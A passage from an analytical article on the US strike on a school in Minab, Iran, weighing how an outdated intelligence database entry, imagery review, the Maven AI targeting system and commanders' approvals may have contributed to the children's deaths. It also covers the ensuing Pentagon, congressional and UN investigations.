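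| What AI contributed | Probably nothing | It recommended the site, and staff trusted it too much | It increased the number of strikes beyond what people could check |
| Basis | Former officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign | People involved in the internal review | Inference from the scale of the campaign |

All three trace the original mistake to a human record, but they disagree about whether Maven made people less likely to catch it. Bloomberg's sources were closer to the evidence and spoke after six months of investigation, while much of Semafor's account describes what the military would normally have done. In March, officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. They could be right about the wrong label even if staff later relied on Maven too heavily.

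The third view therefore fits the reports best, but we can't tell from the campaign's scale what happened to one target. A thousand strikes a day make mistakes more likely overall, but this one might also have happened in a much smaller campaign.

None of the accounts suggests that Maven misread an image of the school. Its accuracy in identifying objects, which critics sometimes cite, would matter here only if it had. Air Force Times repeats old Pentagon figures, published in 2024, that Maven correctly identified about 60% of objects, compared with 84% for human analysts.

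### What would have saved the children

The but-for test, applied to each link, depends on how well the other checks would have worked.

| Change | Would it have prevented the deaths? | Was it feasible? |
|---|---|---|
| The DIA's entry says "school" | Almost certainly | Yes, for about ten years |
| The analyst's note reaches the target database | Probably, if someone acts on it | Yes, over seven years |
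| A reviewer compares old and recent images | Probably | Yes |
| Central Command requests the extra vetting | Probably, if it hadn't already | Yes |
| Civilian-harm specialists assess the site | Probably | Yes, if the Pentagon had kept enough staff |
| Planners use the same database without Maven | Unclear | Yes, with a slower campaign |
| Planners use Maven without Claude | Unclear | Yes |
| The approving commander asks when anyone last checked the site | Depends on the answer | Yes |

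The database entry is the strongest candidate for a but-for cause. Military experts told Albergotti that a target identified as a school would have come off the list. It is less certain that linking the analyst's tool to the database would have prevented the strike. CNN reported in July that military systems had displayed warnings that information about the site was out of date, and that users had ignored the warnings. If so, users might have ignored the note too.

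Old images were only part of the problem with the imagery review. The Decoder cites a New York Times report that the images were seven years old, which would date them to about 2019, after the new wall, the entrances and the play area had appeared. Albergotti argues that reviewers who didn't compare older and newer images had little reason to doubt that the area was military. That is plausible for a wall, but a sports field painted on the ground beside a building should have made them question whether the area was military.

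There was also enough time to check the target. The building was a fixed target, and the United States had been preparing targets in Iran for decades. Planners added hundreds of locations in the last weeks before the attack, and the school may have been one of them. Even then, 13 analysts could have spent half an hour on each of 1,000 first-day targets in one 40-hour week. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) concludes that the use of outdated intelligence shows a failure to take all feasible precautions. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led the Pentagon's Maven project, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

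The best counterargument is that Central Command had thousands of targets to check and not enough people. A source told the Post that the volume of data could have overwhelmed the DIA analysts there. But the government set the pace, and it could have postponed the targets that nobody had checked recently.

Maven's effect is the hardest to judge. A former senior defence official told the Post it would be surprising if the site had not already been on a target list. If commanders would have chosen it for the first day without Maven, then Maven did not change the outcome. But the list held thousands of targets, and if Maven's ranking put the school in the first wave, the strike might otherwise have come later or not at all.

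A delay of even a few hours could have saved most of the children. The school was already closing because of attacks elsewhere, and parents were on their way to collect their children when the missiles hit. Maven could therefore be a but-for cause of the deaths even if it was not the reason the building became a target.

Civilian-harm specialists would probably have noticed the school if they had reviewed the site, since finding such places was their job. Whether they would have reached it in time depends on how many targets they had to review. Central Command could have made a timely review more likely by giving them the fixed targets in towns first.

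Like the pharmacist in the infusion example, the commander should be compared with a careful peer. A careful commander would have asked when someone had last verified the site and, if the answer was "years ago", ordered a check. If the screen wrongly showed or a subordinate wrongly said that the information was current, the failure lay with whoever supplied that answer.

The second missile raises a separate question, because an attacker must suspend an attack once it becomes clear that the target is civilian. The mission describes the gap between the missiles as brief. Unless someone was watching live images of the school, the attackers probably had too little time to recognise the mistake.

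### Records that could settle the dispute

The military should hold records that would answer most of these questions, but it has not published them.

| Record | What it could establish |
|---|---|
| Full history of the database entry | Who was responsible for it, and when anyone last reviewed it |
| The analyst's 2019 note, with a list of who opened it | Whether it identified a school, and whether any planner knew |
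| Images each reviewer opened, with dates | Whether a careful person would have seen the school |
| Target lists from before and after Maven's ranking | Whether Maven moved the school into the first day's strikes |
| Claude's inputs and outputs for the site | Whether it received, repeated or overlooked any sign of a school |
| Warnings that the data was old | Who saw them and what they did next |
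| The approval screen, with the time spent on it | What the commander knew, and whether the approval involved any real check |

The target lists matter most for the argument over AI. If the school was already in the first wave before planners used Maven, Semafor's account is largely right. If it was added only after Maven ranked the targets, investigators could rerun the ranking twice, once with the building labelled as a school and once with only the date of the last check made more prominent. The first run would test the effect of the database entry, and the second would test whether Maven gave enough weight to the age of its data.

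A replay cannot show how closely a commander would have read a different screen. To find out, investigators would have to test other officers on the same file, as the hospital could test other pharmacists.

### Investigations and demands for answers

The military opened a fuller investigation in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. The findings went to Central Command in April. An official quoted by Egypt Independent blamed the later delay on the need to examine years of failures across several layers of the military. That is a reasonable explanation for a long inquiry, but it fits poorly with the Pentagon's delay in reviewing the intelligence, where the failures apparently began.

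The government had less reason to delay accepting responsibility. A US official told the Associated Press that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school site had been struck (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). President Trump nevertheless blamed Iran at first, and later said he would accept the investigation's findings.

Members of Congress have mostly asked for information. In March, more than 120 House Democrats asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth how far the military had used AI and whether it would investigate the attack as a war crime. In July, lawmakers demanded the findings (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). Representative Jason Crow wrote in October to ask for a publication date by the 26th. Two days after his letter, Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids*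 (2026) reported that the Pentagon planned to withhold the report until after the November elections. Representative Thomas Massie, a Republican, has cited the strike in an article of impeachment against Hegseth. The article alleges that changes to the Pentagon's civilian-protection systems contributed to the deaths.

In its September report, the UN mission found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, in Minab and in a strike on the city of Lamerd the same day. Central Command denies responsibility for the Lamerd strike. Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026) lists the mission's demands, which include full compensation for victims, independent investigations and accountability for those responsible. The report isn't binding, though courts could use it later.

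The mission concluded that the United States was aware of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building and acted recklessly in striking the school. Recklessness would be enough for a war crime under *Galić*, but probably not under the usual reading of the International Criminal Court's statute. The finding is hard to test without American records, and the US government did not answer when the mission asked in June for information and meetings.

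The unnamed sources mostly describe people who never realised that the building was a school, which is carelessness rather than recklessness. The warnings CNN reported could support the mission's view only if the people who chose or approved the target saw them and understood that the building might be civilian. If none of them did, the United States would still have breached its duty to verify the target, even though no individual would have committed a war crime.

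The Pentagon has not publicly named anyone it holds responsible, whether an analyst, a commander or a supplier.
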